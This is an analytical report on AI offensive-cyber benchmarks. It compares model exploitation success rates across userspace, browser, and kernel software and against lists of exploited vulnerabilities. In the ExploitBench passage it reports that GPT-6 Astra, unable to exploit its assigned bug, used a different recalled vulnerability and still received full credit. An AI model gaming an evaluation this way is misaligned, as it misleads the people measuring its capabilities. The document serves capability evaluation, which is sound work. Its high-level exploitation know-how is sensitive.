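Success rates for rehosting tools also depend on what counts as a running device. *FirmPilot* compares its system with an older tool, FirmAE, by testing whether the emulated device responds on the network and serves a web page. A device could pass both tests even if the vulnerable service did not work.

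ReproBench includes a firewall and a network switch, both from Zyxel, but no suite appears to be devoted to the firewalls and remote-access gateways that large organizations use to protect their networks. Some manufacturers sell these products as virtual machines, which would avoid the emulation problem, but a benchmark builder would still need a licence and an old version.

### Windows and other closed-source products

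Windows runs well in a virtual machine, so it poses a similar technical problem to the Linux kernel. But a benchmark team can't give out licensed copies of Windows the way anyone may share an old Linux kernel. Jang and colleagues therefore publish scripts that let authorized users build the KEX-bench tasks from their own copies. This makes the benchmark harder to set up, but other researchers can still reproduce it.

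Each Windows task uses two virtual machines. One runs the vulnerable version of Windows, and the other runs a debugger that can inspect the first machine's memory even after a crash. The agent has no source code, so it uses a decompiler, which turns a compiled program into approximate source code, to compare the vulnerable driver with the repaired one. A saved copy of the disk restores the vulnerable machine between attempts.

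The 20 Windows CVEs involve 11 components, and four of the CVEs are in one driver, clfs.sys. In every task, the attacker can already run a program on the computer and tries to gain control of the kernel. The suite does not test attacks from another computer or attacks on products such as Office and Exchange.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) avoids rebuilding known CVEs. Agents look for any vulnerability in a compiled Windows kernel component, and an AI judge compares their explanations with evidence from replayed crashes. This makes targets easier to add, but the benchmark is not a real-CVE suite, and its results depend partly on the judge.

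For other closed-source products, benchmark builders may struggle to find the vulnerable version. Companies often withdraw old installers, and a copy from an unofficial site may not be genuine. One update may also combine many fixes and describe each in a sentence or two, so builders have to work out which change belongs to which CVE.

Working without source code is a separate problem from licensing, and benchmarks can test it on its own. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gives agents two compiled versions of real software, one vulnerable and one repaired. The agents must find the flaw, trigger it and exploit it in a running service. Benchmark builders could make similar tasks from open-source programs by withholding the source code, which would avoid most licensing problems.

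MobileCybench gives some evidence of how much source code helps. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents the source code, the success rate across all agents rose only from 28.8% to 32.8%, although the number of different vulnerabilities they found rose from 12 to 17. The effect could be larger for commercial products. The models may have seen the code of the open-source apps in this test during training, and Android apps are often easier to decompile than C or C++ programs.

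Hosted services are the only type in the table that outsiders can't package at all. An operator could test agents on a private copy of its own service, including old versions with known flaws. Others couldn't repeat the test, so they would have to trust the operator's results.

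## What happens to results when the software type changes

Three suites from 2026 cover software that most benchmarks leave out. ExploitGym sets the same task in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, so it allows the most direct comparison. KEX-bench compares the Linux and Windows kernels. ExploitBench covers only V8 but records how far each attack gets.

### ExploitGym's results by software type

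Most of ExploitGym's exploitation tasks involve userspace software, meaning ordinary programs that run outside the kernel. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, published in May 2026, each agent had one attempt at each task, lasting up to two hours, with standard defences turned off.

| Model | Userspace (520 tasks) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 157 (17.5%) |
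| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 120 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 15 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 | 12 (1.3%) |

The three strongest models succeeded on about the same percentage of V8 tasks as userspace tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. The raw success counts make V8 look harder because the suite has nearly three times as many userspace tasks. The weaker models did slightly worse on V8, but with only two successes each, this could easily be chance.

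Kernel tasks were harder for every model in the table, but by very different amounts. Mythos Preview's success rate was 70% lower on kernel tasks than on userspace tasks, while GPT-5.5's was only about 17% lower. GPT-5.4 solved 53 tasks outside the kernel but only one in it. So we can't estimate a model's kernel score by lowering its userspace score by a fixed percentage.

Kernel tasks are hard partly because all the programs on a computer share the kernel's heap. An attacker often needs two pieces of data to sit next to each other in memory, and other programs keep disturbing the arrangement. A failed attempt may also crash the whole machine and leave little information about what went wrong. These difficulties don't explain why GPT-5.5 did better on kernel tasks than Mythos Preview.

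The rates also depend on how many of the bugs are exploitable, which nobody knows. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task. If half of the userspace bugs were unexploitable, Mythos Preview's 20.6% would mean it solved about 41% of the exploitable ones. Some of the kernel bugs come from kernelCTF, where researchers had already submitted working exploits, so the exploitable share may be higher among kernel bugs. In that case, the table would understate how much harder kernel bugs are to exploit than userspace bugs.

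### How the mix of tasks decides the leader

Mythos Preview leads on the whole suite, but GPT-5.5 leads on kernels. The pooled ranking therefore depends on the share of kernel tasks, which is 21.5% in ExploitGym. Suppose a suite had only userspace and kernel tasks, with *k* as the share of kernel tasks. Mythos Preview's lead in percentage points would be:

lead = 6.9 × (1 − *k*) − 5.2 × *k*

GPT-5.5 trails the other model by 6.9 points on userspace tasks (20.6 − 13.7) but leads it by 5.2 points on kernel tasks (11.4 − 6.2). The two models would tie if the share of kernel tasks, *k*, were 6.9 / (6.9 + 5.2), or about 57%. With a larger share, GPT-5.5 would come first.

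If V8 tasks replaced the userspace tasks, the two models would tie with about 53% kernel tasks. In any suite that combines all three types, the lead would therefore change somewhere between 53% and 57% kernel tasks. With the three types weighted equally, Mythos Preview would still lead GPT-5.5, 15.8% to 13.2%. But GPT-5.5 does better on kernel tasks, so someone mainly interested in Linux kernel attacks would rank the models differently from someone who reads the pooled score.

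The reversal rests on a difference of ten kernel tasks, so it is much less certain than Mythos Preview's userspace lead.

| | Measured lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on userspace | 6.9 points | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.5 on kernels | 5.2 points | −0.5 to 10.8 |

The 95% interval for the difference between the two models on kernel tasks just includes zero, so the results are compatible with the models being equally good at them. If they are, Mythos Preview would stay ahead whatever the mix of tasks. The 95% interval for the share of kernel tasks at which the models would tie therefore starts at about 27% and has no upper limit.

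These intervals treat the two sets of results as independent samples, although both models attempted the same tasks. A better test would look only at the kernel tasks that exactly one model solved. If GPT-5.5 solved all 12 of Mythos Preview's tasks plus ten more, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about 0.2% of the time. If the models solved none of the same kernel tasks, the figure would be about 12%. Wang and colleagues report the overlap for the whole suite but not for kernels.

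The two models were also tested slightly differently. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. An AI judge had to confirm that each attack used the intended bug, and for Mythos Preview this judge was always Claude. GPT-5.5's successes went to two judges, one based on Claude and one on GPT-5.5, and people settled any disagreements. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 attacks, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an attack that used an unrelated bug. Such mistakes could have raised Mythos Preview's score slightly.

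Counting only attacks through the intended bug matters more. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, including attacks through other bugs. If all of these counted, Mythos Preview's overall lead would shrink from 4.1 points to 1.8.

### Results with standard defences on

Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with standard defences switched on. The table shows how many of those successes each model could repeat. Models not in the table couldn't repeat any.

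| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 |

The defences also change which software type each model does best on. With the defences off, each model did about equally well on userspace and V8 tasks, and worse on kernels. With them on, Mythos Preview does best on V8, succeeding on 9.2% of all V8 tasks compared with 4.8% of userspace tasks. GPT-5.5 does best on kernels, at 4.1%.

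However, the defences differ by software type. All three types use some form of address randomization, which makes it harder to predict where data will be in memory, but V8 adds its heap sandbox and the kernel tasks restrict user namespaces. This experiment therefore can't show whether a model struggled with the software or with its defences.

### Linux and Windows kernels

KEX-bench, by Jang and colleagues, requires an agent to take one step towards control of a kernel, such as reading or overwriting its memory. The agent receives a description of the vulnerability and the fix. In an easier setting, it also receives a reference proof of concept. Jang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that lets the model use tools. The table shows the five strongest.

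| Agent program and model | Linux | Windows | Linux, with reference | Windows, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 14 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 23 of 25 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 25 | 5 of 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 12 of 25 | 7 of 20 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 25 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 25 | 6 of 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 of 25 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 25 | 5 of 20 |

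The best combination solved 56% of the Linux tasks but only 5% of the Windows tasks. With a reference, it solved 92% and 40%.

Much of the gap appears before exploitation begins. Without a reference, Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed kernel fault in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks, but crashed Windows in only 5 of 20. A reference helps with this step by showing the agent how to reach the bug, but even with one, the agent failed at 12 of the 20 Windows tasks and only 2 of the 25 Linux tasks.

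Jang and colleagues warn against treating this as a pure effect of the operating system, because several other things differ as well.

The Windows tasks come without source code and use a second virtual machine for the debugger. They always require a write to a chosen address, whereas the Linux tasks require one of four other effects. The limit on tool calls is 300 for Windows and 200 for Linux.

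The Linux tasks most similar to the Windows ones are probably the four that require overwriting kernel memory. Opus 4.6 solved two of them without a reference and all four with one. This suggests that the required effect is not the only reason the Windows tasks are harder, but four tasks is a very small sample, and the Windows requirement is stricter because the agent can't choose the address.

The agent program can also change the size of the gap. With a reference, Sonnet 4.6 solved 76% of the Linux tasks and 25% of the Windows tasks in Claude Code, a gap of 51 percentage points. In OpenCode, with the same tools and call limits, it solved 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 points. GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly the same on both, with 24% on Linux and 25% on Windows. An estimate of how much harder Windows is would therefore depend heavily on which model and agent program someone tested.

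When Jang and colleagues reran five failed Windows tasks with revised instructions and a higher limit of 600 calls, only one succeeded.

They also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex five more times with a reference. On Linux, it solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 tasks per run and solved 21 at least once, so a failure in any one run was often bad luck. On Windows, it solved between 3 and 6 of the 20 tasks per run and failed the same 13 every time. The Windows score of 7 in the table is higher than in any of these five later runs, although they used a revised prompt. GPT-5.4's lead over Sonnet 4.6 on Windows, 7 tasks to 5 in Claude Code, is therefore too small to mean much.

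### How far attacks get in V8

Unlike ExploitGym, ExploitBench gives credit for partial attacks. Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts at each of 41 V8 bugs, with up to 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool use. The table shows the number of bugs on which each model reached each stage in at least one attempt. V8's heap sandbox was always on.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
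|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Gains some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Gets information or control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs arbitrary code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, Gemini and Kimi would all have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test of code execution. The stage-by-stage results show that Kimi could trigger many bugs but couldn't use any of them to control memory. Gemini gained control of memory on more bugs than GPT-5.5 did, but never got outside the sandbox.

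V8's sandbox was the main obstacle for the stronger models. Mythos Preview gained some control inside it on 35 bugs, escaped it on 21 of them, and ran arbitrary code on 18 of those. A single success rate for V8 would not show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

Reaching the faulty code is weak evidence of hacking ability here, because the agents receive the fix and can see which lines it changes. Some fixes also include a test that triggers the bug.

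The kind of bug also matters within V8. Most models did better on bugs in WebAssembly, a format that lets web pages run compiled code, than on bugs in V8's compiler. Lee and Brumley suggest this is because the relevant code for WebAssembly bugs is in one place and the route to controlling memory is short. Compiler bugs require an agent to follow a program through several rounds of optimization. The difference largely disappeared for Mythos Preview, whose 18 complete successes included bugs of both kinds. A different selection of V8 bugs could therefore have changed the other models' results much more than Mythos Preview's.

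Extra prompts that urged the models to continue or to test their work had mixed effects. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 of the 41 bugs, counting its runs with and without these prompts together. With the prompts, Gemini gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 8 bugs, down from 16 without them, but failed connections to the model's service also ended more of its runs early.

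Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of the V8 bugs in ExploitBench, but on only 9% of the V8 tasks in ExploitGym with the defences on. Extra attempts in ExploitBench explain part of this gap. For the 18 bugs it exploited, typically two of the three attempts succeeded, so a single attempt at each bug in the suite would probably have given a score of roughly 30%. ExploitBench also provides the fix, which ExploitGym withholds by default, and ExploitBench's bugs come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so more of them may be exploitable. These differences between the suites changed the result as much as a switch to another software type might.

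### The software and the task

By mid-2026, the best models were triggering more than 80% of the bugs in CyberGym. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Tech Jacks Solutions lists 83.1% for Mythos Preview on all 1,507 tasks, but warns against comparing that figure directly with the scores in the original CyberGym paper, which come from a subset of 300 tasks.

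CyberGym scores are too close together to separate strong models. GPT-5.5-Cyber led GPT-5.5 by only 3.8 points on CyberGym, but by about 13.5 points on ExploitGym (39.5% to 25.95%). GPT-5.5 had scored 13.4% in ExploitGym's original two-hour test, so the later test must have used different conditions, perhaps including more time.

Scores fall from over 80% on CyberGym to under 20% on ExploitGym, but not necessarily because the software is harder. Most of ExploitGym's userspace tasks come from CyberGym's collection, so comparing those tasks with CyberGym changes the task while keeping the software roughly the same.

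| | Triggering: Mythos Preview | Triggering: GPT-5.5 | Exploiting: Mythos Preview | Exploiting: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 83.1% | 81.8% | 20.6% | 13.7% |
| V8 | 90% | 66% | 20.5% | 14.6% |
| Linux kernel | No comparable result | No comparable result | 6.2% | 11.4% |

The first row uses CyberGym for triggering, and the V8 row uses ExploitBench. All the exploitation figures come from ExploitGym with the defences off.

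On userspace software, Mythos Preview scores about 62 points lower when it has to exploit bugs rather than only trigger them, and GPT-5.5 scores 68 points lower. Moving from exploiting userspace software to exploiting kernels lowers their scores by 14 and 2 points, respectively. Most of the drop from CyberGym to ExploitGym therefore comes from the harder task.

The effect of kernels looks small in percentage points, partly because the exploitation scores are already low. Mythos Preview was about three times as likely to exploit a userspace bug as a kernel bug, while GPT-5.5 was 1.2 times as likely, so software type matters a lot for Mythos Preview and fairly little for GPT-5.5. By comparison, Mythos Preview was four times as likely to trigger a userspace bug as to exploit one, and GPT-5.5 was 6.0 times as likely.

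The comparison between tasks is rough. CyberGym includes bugs that nobody could exploit, so some of the 62-point fall is unrelated to skill. The V8 triggering scores count the best of three attempts and come from agents that had the fix. Triggering also isn't easy on every kind of software, since KEX-bench recorded few Windows crashes.

### GPT-6 Astra and newer Claude models

The newest scores are much higher. The table comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The last column shows scores on a test OpenAI built from V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended.

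| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Recent V8 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not listed | 30.4% | Not listed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not listed | 28.4% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | Not listed |

The ExploitGym scores are not directly comparable with those from May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an updated version that has 869 tasks and keeps agents offline. OpenAI also removed the time limit for its own models, though it says this made little difference.

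OpenAI reports only a pooled ExploitGym score for GPT-6 Astra, so the model's ability on kernels remains unclear. Its score of 42.4% corresponds to about 368 successes. The suite has 683 userspace and V8 tasks and 186 kernel tasks, so the model could have reached that total by solving all of the kernel tasks or none of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the pooled score can't rule them out. It also can't be used to repeat the reweighting calculation above or to check whether the leader still changes on kernels.

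The 100% on ExploitBench should also be read with caution. The score averages partial credit, and a model earns full marks for a bug if it runs arbitrary code in any of five attempts. OpenAI believes knowledge of old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the bug it was given, so it recalled a different V8 vulnerability and used it instead. ExploitBench still gave it full credit, whereas ExploitGym's judge is supposed to reject such an attack.

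GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the recent V8 bugs. The fall from 100% can't all be due to familiarity with the old bugs, because this test is also harder in other ways. The agent must exploit the specified bug in official Chrome releases as well as in V8, which may not be possible for some of the 20 bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, partly because of the 300-turn limit, and reached 11.5% when fewer of its runs hit a limit.

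Triggering bugs is still much easier than exploiting them, even in browsers. GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% on the version of SEC-bench Pro that asks agents to trigger bugs in V8 and SpiderMonkey.

OpenAI gives results by software type for Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 targets. The agent gets the source code and has to find and exploit a flaw. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown.

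| Type of target | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which run other programs' code | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| File parsers | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Proxies that control outgoing network traffic | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-6 Astra did better on runtimes than on file parsers, the type that dominates suites built from OSS-Fuzz. With so few targets, the difference could be due to chance, or OpenAI may have picked easier runtimes. But nobody could have predicted the model's results on the other two types from a high score on file parsers alone.

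Results were very different for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, with eight attempts at each. The test scores models by the value of their simulated thefts. Mythos Preview's total was $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model's. A dollar score has its own weighting problem, because one valuable contract can count for more than several small ones.

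## How far a score supports a claim about overall capability

Success rates vary so much between software types that a claim about a model's overall hacking ability needs to be tied to a stated set of vulnerabilities. For a claim about how dangerous the model is, one sensible choice is the vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. A hospital that wants to know how well an agent could test the hospital's systems would choose a different set.

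### Which software attackers target

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* lists 1,805 entries as of November 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November, 45% more than in the same period of 2025. The 2026 additions involve 123 vendors, led by Microsoft with 41 entries and Cisco with 22. Windows (14) and the Linux kernel (9) have the most entries of any product.

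*What Attackers Actually Exploited* (Sethuraman, 2026) lists the product and flaw for all 75 additions from April to June 2026. The table sorts them by software type and adds the closest benchmark coverage.

| Software type | Entries | Share | Examples | Closest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server and management software, mostly commercial | 28 | 37% | Exchange, PeopleSoft, SimpleHelp | Very little |
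| Network equipment and its controllers | 16 | 21% | Cisco SD-WAN Manager, Palo Alto firewalls | A few devices in ReproBench |
| Desktop programs | 9 | 12% | Acrobat, Excel, Microsoft Defender | Open-source file parsers only |
| Operating systems | 8 | 11% | Windows, Linux, Android | Linux in ExploitGym, Linux and Windows kernels in KEX-bench |
| PHP and Python web applications | 7 | 9% | Drupal, LiteLLM | CVE-Bench |
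| Browsers | 4 | 5% | Chromium, Internet Explorer | V8 in ExploitGym and ExploitBench |
| Tampered releases | 3 | 4% | TanStack, Daemon Tools Lite | None |

Some of these labels are debatable. Cisco's SD-WAN Manager, for example, is server software that controls network equipment. The tampered releases are a special case because attackers put malicious code into software that people then installed, so there was no ordinary bug for a benchmark to rebuild.

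None of the 75 entries is for an open-source C or C++ library of the kind that makes up most of CyberGym. Only ten are clearly memory errors, though two more may be, and five of the ten have CVE numbers from 2008 to 2010. Missing login checks, unsafe file handling and command injection are more typical of the list.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's latest annual count of zero-days, lists 90 vulnerabilities that attackers used in 2025 before a fix was public. Operating systems accounted for 39, including 15 on mobile devices. Another 43 were in enterprise products, with about half of those in security and networking products, and browsers accounted for less than 10%. Roughly 35% of the vulnerabilities involved memory corruption. CyberGym's focus on memory errors therefore matches these zero-days better than its focus on fuzzed libraries does.

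Severity scores are a poor substitute for evidence that attackers have exploited a bug. Lee and colleagues cite the many high and critical scores in SEC-bench's CVE data as a sign of its real-world relevance, and CVE-Bench accepts only critical flaws. But *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a comparison by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), shows that only 35% of the entries in CISA's catalog had a critical score in September 2026, so CVE-Bench's severity rule alone would exclude nearly two thirds of them.

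### Biases in the lists of attacked vulnerabilities

Lists of attacked vulnerabilities also have selection rules. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear action for users to take, such as installing an update, to be added to its list. Flaws in hosted services will often fail these tests. Failed attacks count as exploitation, but scanning and published proofs of concept don't. US federal agencies have to fix every flaw on the list, so it may also favour products they use.

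VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities draws on different sources from CISA's and has a very different mix of software. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, while CISA added 146 to its list. One third of VulnCheck's entries are in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. Of the 75 vulnerabilities in CISA's April-to-June list, only three are in this category (Drupal, Kentico and an editor for Joomla).

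Part of the difference comes from who reports attacks. Patchstack was the first to report 70 of VulnCheck's 495 entries, and Wordfence was the first to report another 20. Both companies specialize in WordPress, so they see attacks that an agency focused on government networks could miss, but they are less likely to notice an attack on a phone.

CISA's KEV list also omits many exploited flaws in network equipment. Garrity (2026) found that it included only 23.7% of the exploited flaws VulnCheck had identified in such devices. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable computers as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on them using 61 of the vulnerabilities it had newly identified as exploited. Only 12 of those 61 were in KEV.

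Decoys mostly record attacks on services that anyone can reach over the internet, so they miss attacks that start when someone opens a malicious PDF. CIRCL compared five lists covering 2,968 vulnerabilities in total and found that only 42% of the vulnerabilities had both first-hand observations and reports as evidence.

Google's count includes only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues say it probably understates attacks on network devices, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intrusions. They attribute the fall in browser zero-days partly to better defences and partly to attackers hiding their work more successfully. Mobile counts can also rise because one attack on a phone may use three or more vulnerabilities, each counted separately.

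All these lists count vulnerabilities regardless of how many victims each one had. A flaw that spies used against one ministry has the same weight as one that criminals used against thousands of shops. Sethuraman notes that CISA doesn't publish attack counts, so its catalogue can't be used to weight flaws by how often they were attacked.

### Limits on the overall success rate

Even a perfect list of attacked vulnerabilities would leave the problem of categories without tasks. Suppose *u* is the share of the target population that a suite doesn't cover, *r* is the agent's success rate on the covered part, and *s* is its unknown success rate on the rest. Then:

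overall rate = (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u* × *s*

The suite gives no information about *s*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate must therefore lie between these limits:

(1 − *u*) × *r* ≤ overall rate ≤ (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u*

The limits are always *u* apart. Adding tasks in categories already covered can make *r* more precise, but it can't bring the limits closer together.

PHP and Python web applications make up 7 of the 75 entries in CISA's April-to-June list, so for a suite that covers only those, *u* is 68/75, or about 0.91. The table uses two values for *r*. One is GPT-4o's actual score of roughly 15% on CVE-Bench when Zhu and colleagues gave it information about each vulnerability. The other, 90%, is an invented score for a much stronger agent.

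| Target population and covered part | *u* | Overall rate if *r* = 15% | Overall rate if *r* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, April–June 2026: PHP and Python web applications | 0.91 | 1.4% to 92.1% | 8.4% to 99.1% |
| CISA, April–June 2026: also V8, the Linux kernel and Windows kernel drivers | 0.85 | 2.2% to 87.5% | 13.2% to 98.5% |
| VulnCheck, January–June 2026: content management systems | 0.67 | 5.0% to 71.7% | 30.0% to 96.7% |

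In the first row, the agent's score on the suite rises sixfold, but the two agents' ranges still overlap almost completely. Adding V8 and the kernels helps a little, but they account for only four more entries. A perfect CyberGym score wouldn't change either limit, because the list contains none of the libraries CyberGym tests.

Using VulnCheck's list narrows the range, but this row overstates the benchmarks' coverage because it includes every content management system, even those, such as Kentico, that aren't written in PHP or Python.

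The calculation also assumes that the covered tasks are representative of their category, so that CVE-Bench's 32 PHP and Python tasks are about as hard to attack as the seven entries on CISA's list. The CVE-Bench tasks include student demonstration projects, while CISA's seven include Drupal's core and a commercial add-on for online shops. If CISA's entries are harder, the true *r* is lower than the score and both limits are too high.

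Chance variation in the score adds much less uncertainty than the gap in coverage. If an agent solved 29 of the 32 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks would be about 76% to 97%. Using both ends of that interval widens the range of possible success rates on CISA's list only slightly, from about 8%–99% to 7%–100%.

A narrower range requires an assumption about *s*. If experts believed that the agent with *r* = 90% would succeed on between 20% and 60% of the untested flaws, its overall rate would be between 27% and 63%. That range may be more useful for a decision, but it depends far more on the experts' beliefs than on the benchmark.

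### Overestimates and underestimates

A benchmark score may overstate how well an agent would do across all software if the software that is easy to package for testing is also easier to attack. Agents can read the source code of open-source targets and may have seen it in training. The test conditions can also help. ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, gives the agent the build scripts, the compiled program and the command that launches it, and lets the agent reset the target after a failed attempt. An attacker who crashes a company's firewall can't reset it and may alert the company.

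Software can be hard to package for a benchmark for reasons largely unrelated to how hard it is to attack. Licences and missing hardware keep out many commercial products, including some with simple flaws. Sethuraman describes how, under one login configuration, the remote-support product SimpleHelp accepted identity tokens without checking their signatures, so a stranger could pose as a technician. A Lantronix device could run text from the username field as a system command with full privileges.

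Charrier and colleagues found that SQL and command injection were common in enterprise appliances with web interfaces. They note that these flaws often let attackers run code reliably without a complex memory-corruption exploit. An agent that scores badly on ExploitGym could therefore still be good at attacking these appliances, and a benchmark that excludes such appliances would understate its ability.

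These two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. Their sizes also depend on the agent. An agent trained mainly on web security might perform almost as well on an appliance's login page as on CVE-Bench, while one that relies on reading source code might do much worse.

### Would one general skill make the mix unimportant?

One defence of narrow suites is that hacking depends mostly on a general skill. Reading code, forming and testing hypotheses, and recovering from mistakes are useful against any target. If models differ mainly in this skill, a good score on one kind of software should predict good scores on others, and the mix of tasks would matter little.

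ExploitGym gives this argument some support. Across the seven models in its main results, the correlation between successes on ordinary programs and on V8 is 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between ordinary programs and the Linux kernel is lower, at 0.79. In KEX-bench, Jang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and agent program with a reference proof of concept, and the correlation between Linux and Windows results was 0.87.

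These correlations come from small groups that include both very strong and very weak models. Weak models fail at nearly everything, which raises the correlation even if the strong models have different specialities. Risk decisions usually concern the strongest models, and the top two in ExploitGym rank in the opposite order on kernels.

A high correlation also doesn't show how often models will succeed on a new type of software. Students might rank in the same order on an easy exam and a hard one, but get much lower marks on the hard one. A claim about danger depends more on models' success rates than on their ranking.

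KEX-bench shows how uncertain such a prediction can be. Among the six combinations that solved at least one Windows task when they had a reference, success rates on Windows ranged from a third of their Linux rates to slightly above them. If a similar agent solved 60% of the Linux tasks, a reasonable prediction based only on that result could be anywhere from 20% to 63% on Windows. The Linux and Windows kernels also have more in common with each other than a kernel has with a payroll website.

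The general-skill argument supports fairly well the claim that a model that is much stronger on one suite will probably be stronger elsewhere, but it only weakly supports ranking two similar models or estimating *s* closely enough to narrow the limits much.

### Evidence from outside the suites

Other tests and real discoveries can show what a model does on software that the suites leave out. In one example summarized by Jang and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, found an exploitable memory error in the SQLite database that 150 processor-hours of fuzzing had missed. This is good evidence that AI can find bugs that fuzzers miss. But SQLite is an open-source C library, so the discovery is little evidence of what AI can do on other types of software.

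Anthropic's work with Claude Mythos Preview covers more of what the benchmarks leave out. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used browsers and operating systems. It also wrote an exploit that let a remote attacker run code on FreeBSD, an operating system that ExploitGym and KEX-bench don't include. It combined several steps to gain higher privileges on Linux despite address randomization.

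These results show that the model can succeed on such targets, but they don't give a success rate because there is no count of comparable targets it failed on. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox's engine, but the test set-up lacked the browser's usual defences, and some of the exploits may use the same vulnerability.

By mid-2026, VulnCheck could link 126 of Anthropic's 23,019 reported vulnerability findings to published CVEs and one to real attacks. VulnCheck concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. Its figures are useful for judging harm to date, but they are a poor measure of ability, because a vulnerability may have no CVE number if the vendor hasn't released a fix, and defenders who repair a flaw first can stop attackers from ever using it.

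Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI in VulnCheck's wider sample, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. This suggests that AI-found flaws aren't unusually attractive to attackers, but again it doesn't show how often an AI agent could exploit them.

A benchmark with one vulnerability per task can't show whether an agent can find a route through a whole network. The UK AI Security Institute ran a test closer to a complete attack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reports that both models took over a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and its builders hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research.

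The conditions still favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test also covered only one network, so the result doesn't give a success rate for companies in general.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded on this network, although its ExploitGym score was only about 12 points below GPT-6 Astra's. A modest difference on single tasks can become very large over a long attack. In a 20-step attack where any failure ends the attempt, an agent with an 85% chance of success at each step would finish about 4% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would finish about 82%. Real agents can retry, so these figures only illustrate why such a jump may be hard to predict from a benchmark score.

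Together, these results are strong evidence that models can attack more than small open-source programs. They don't include success rates for commercial server software and network equipment, which make up 44 of the 75 entries in CISA's list. They also don't show how agents perform against current iPhones or against a company whose security team is actively defending against them.

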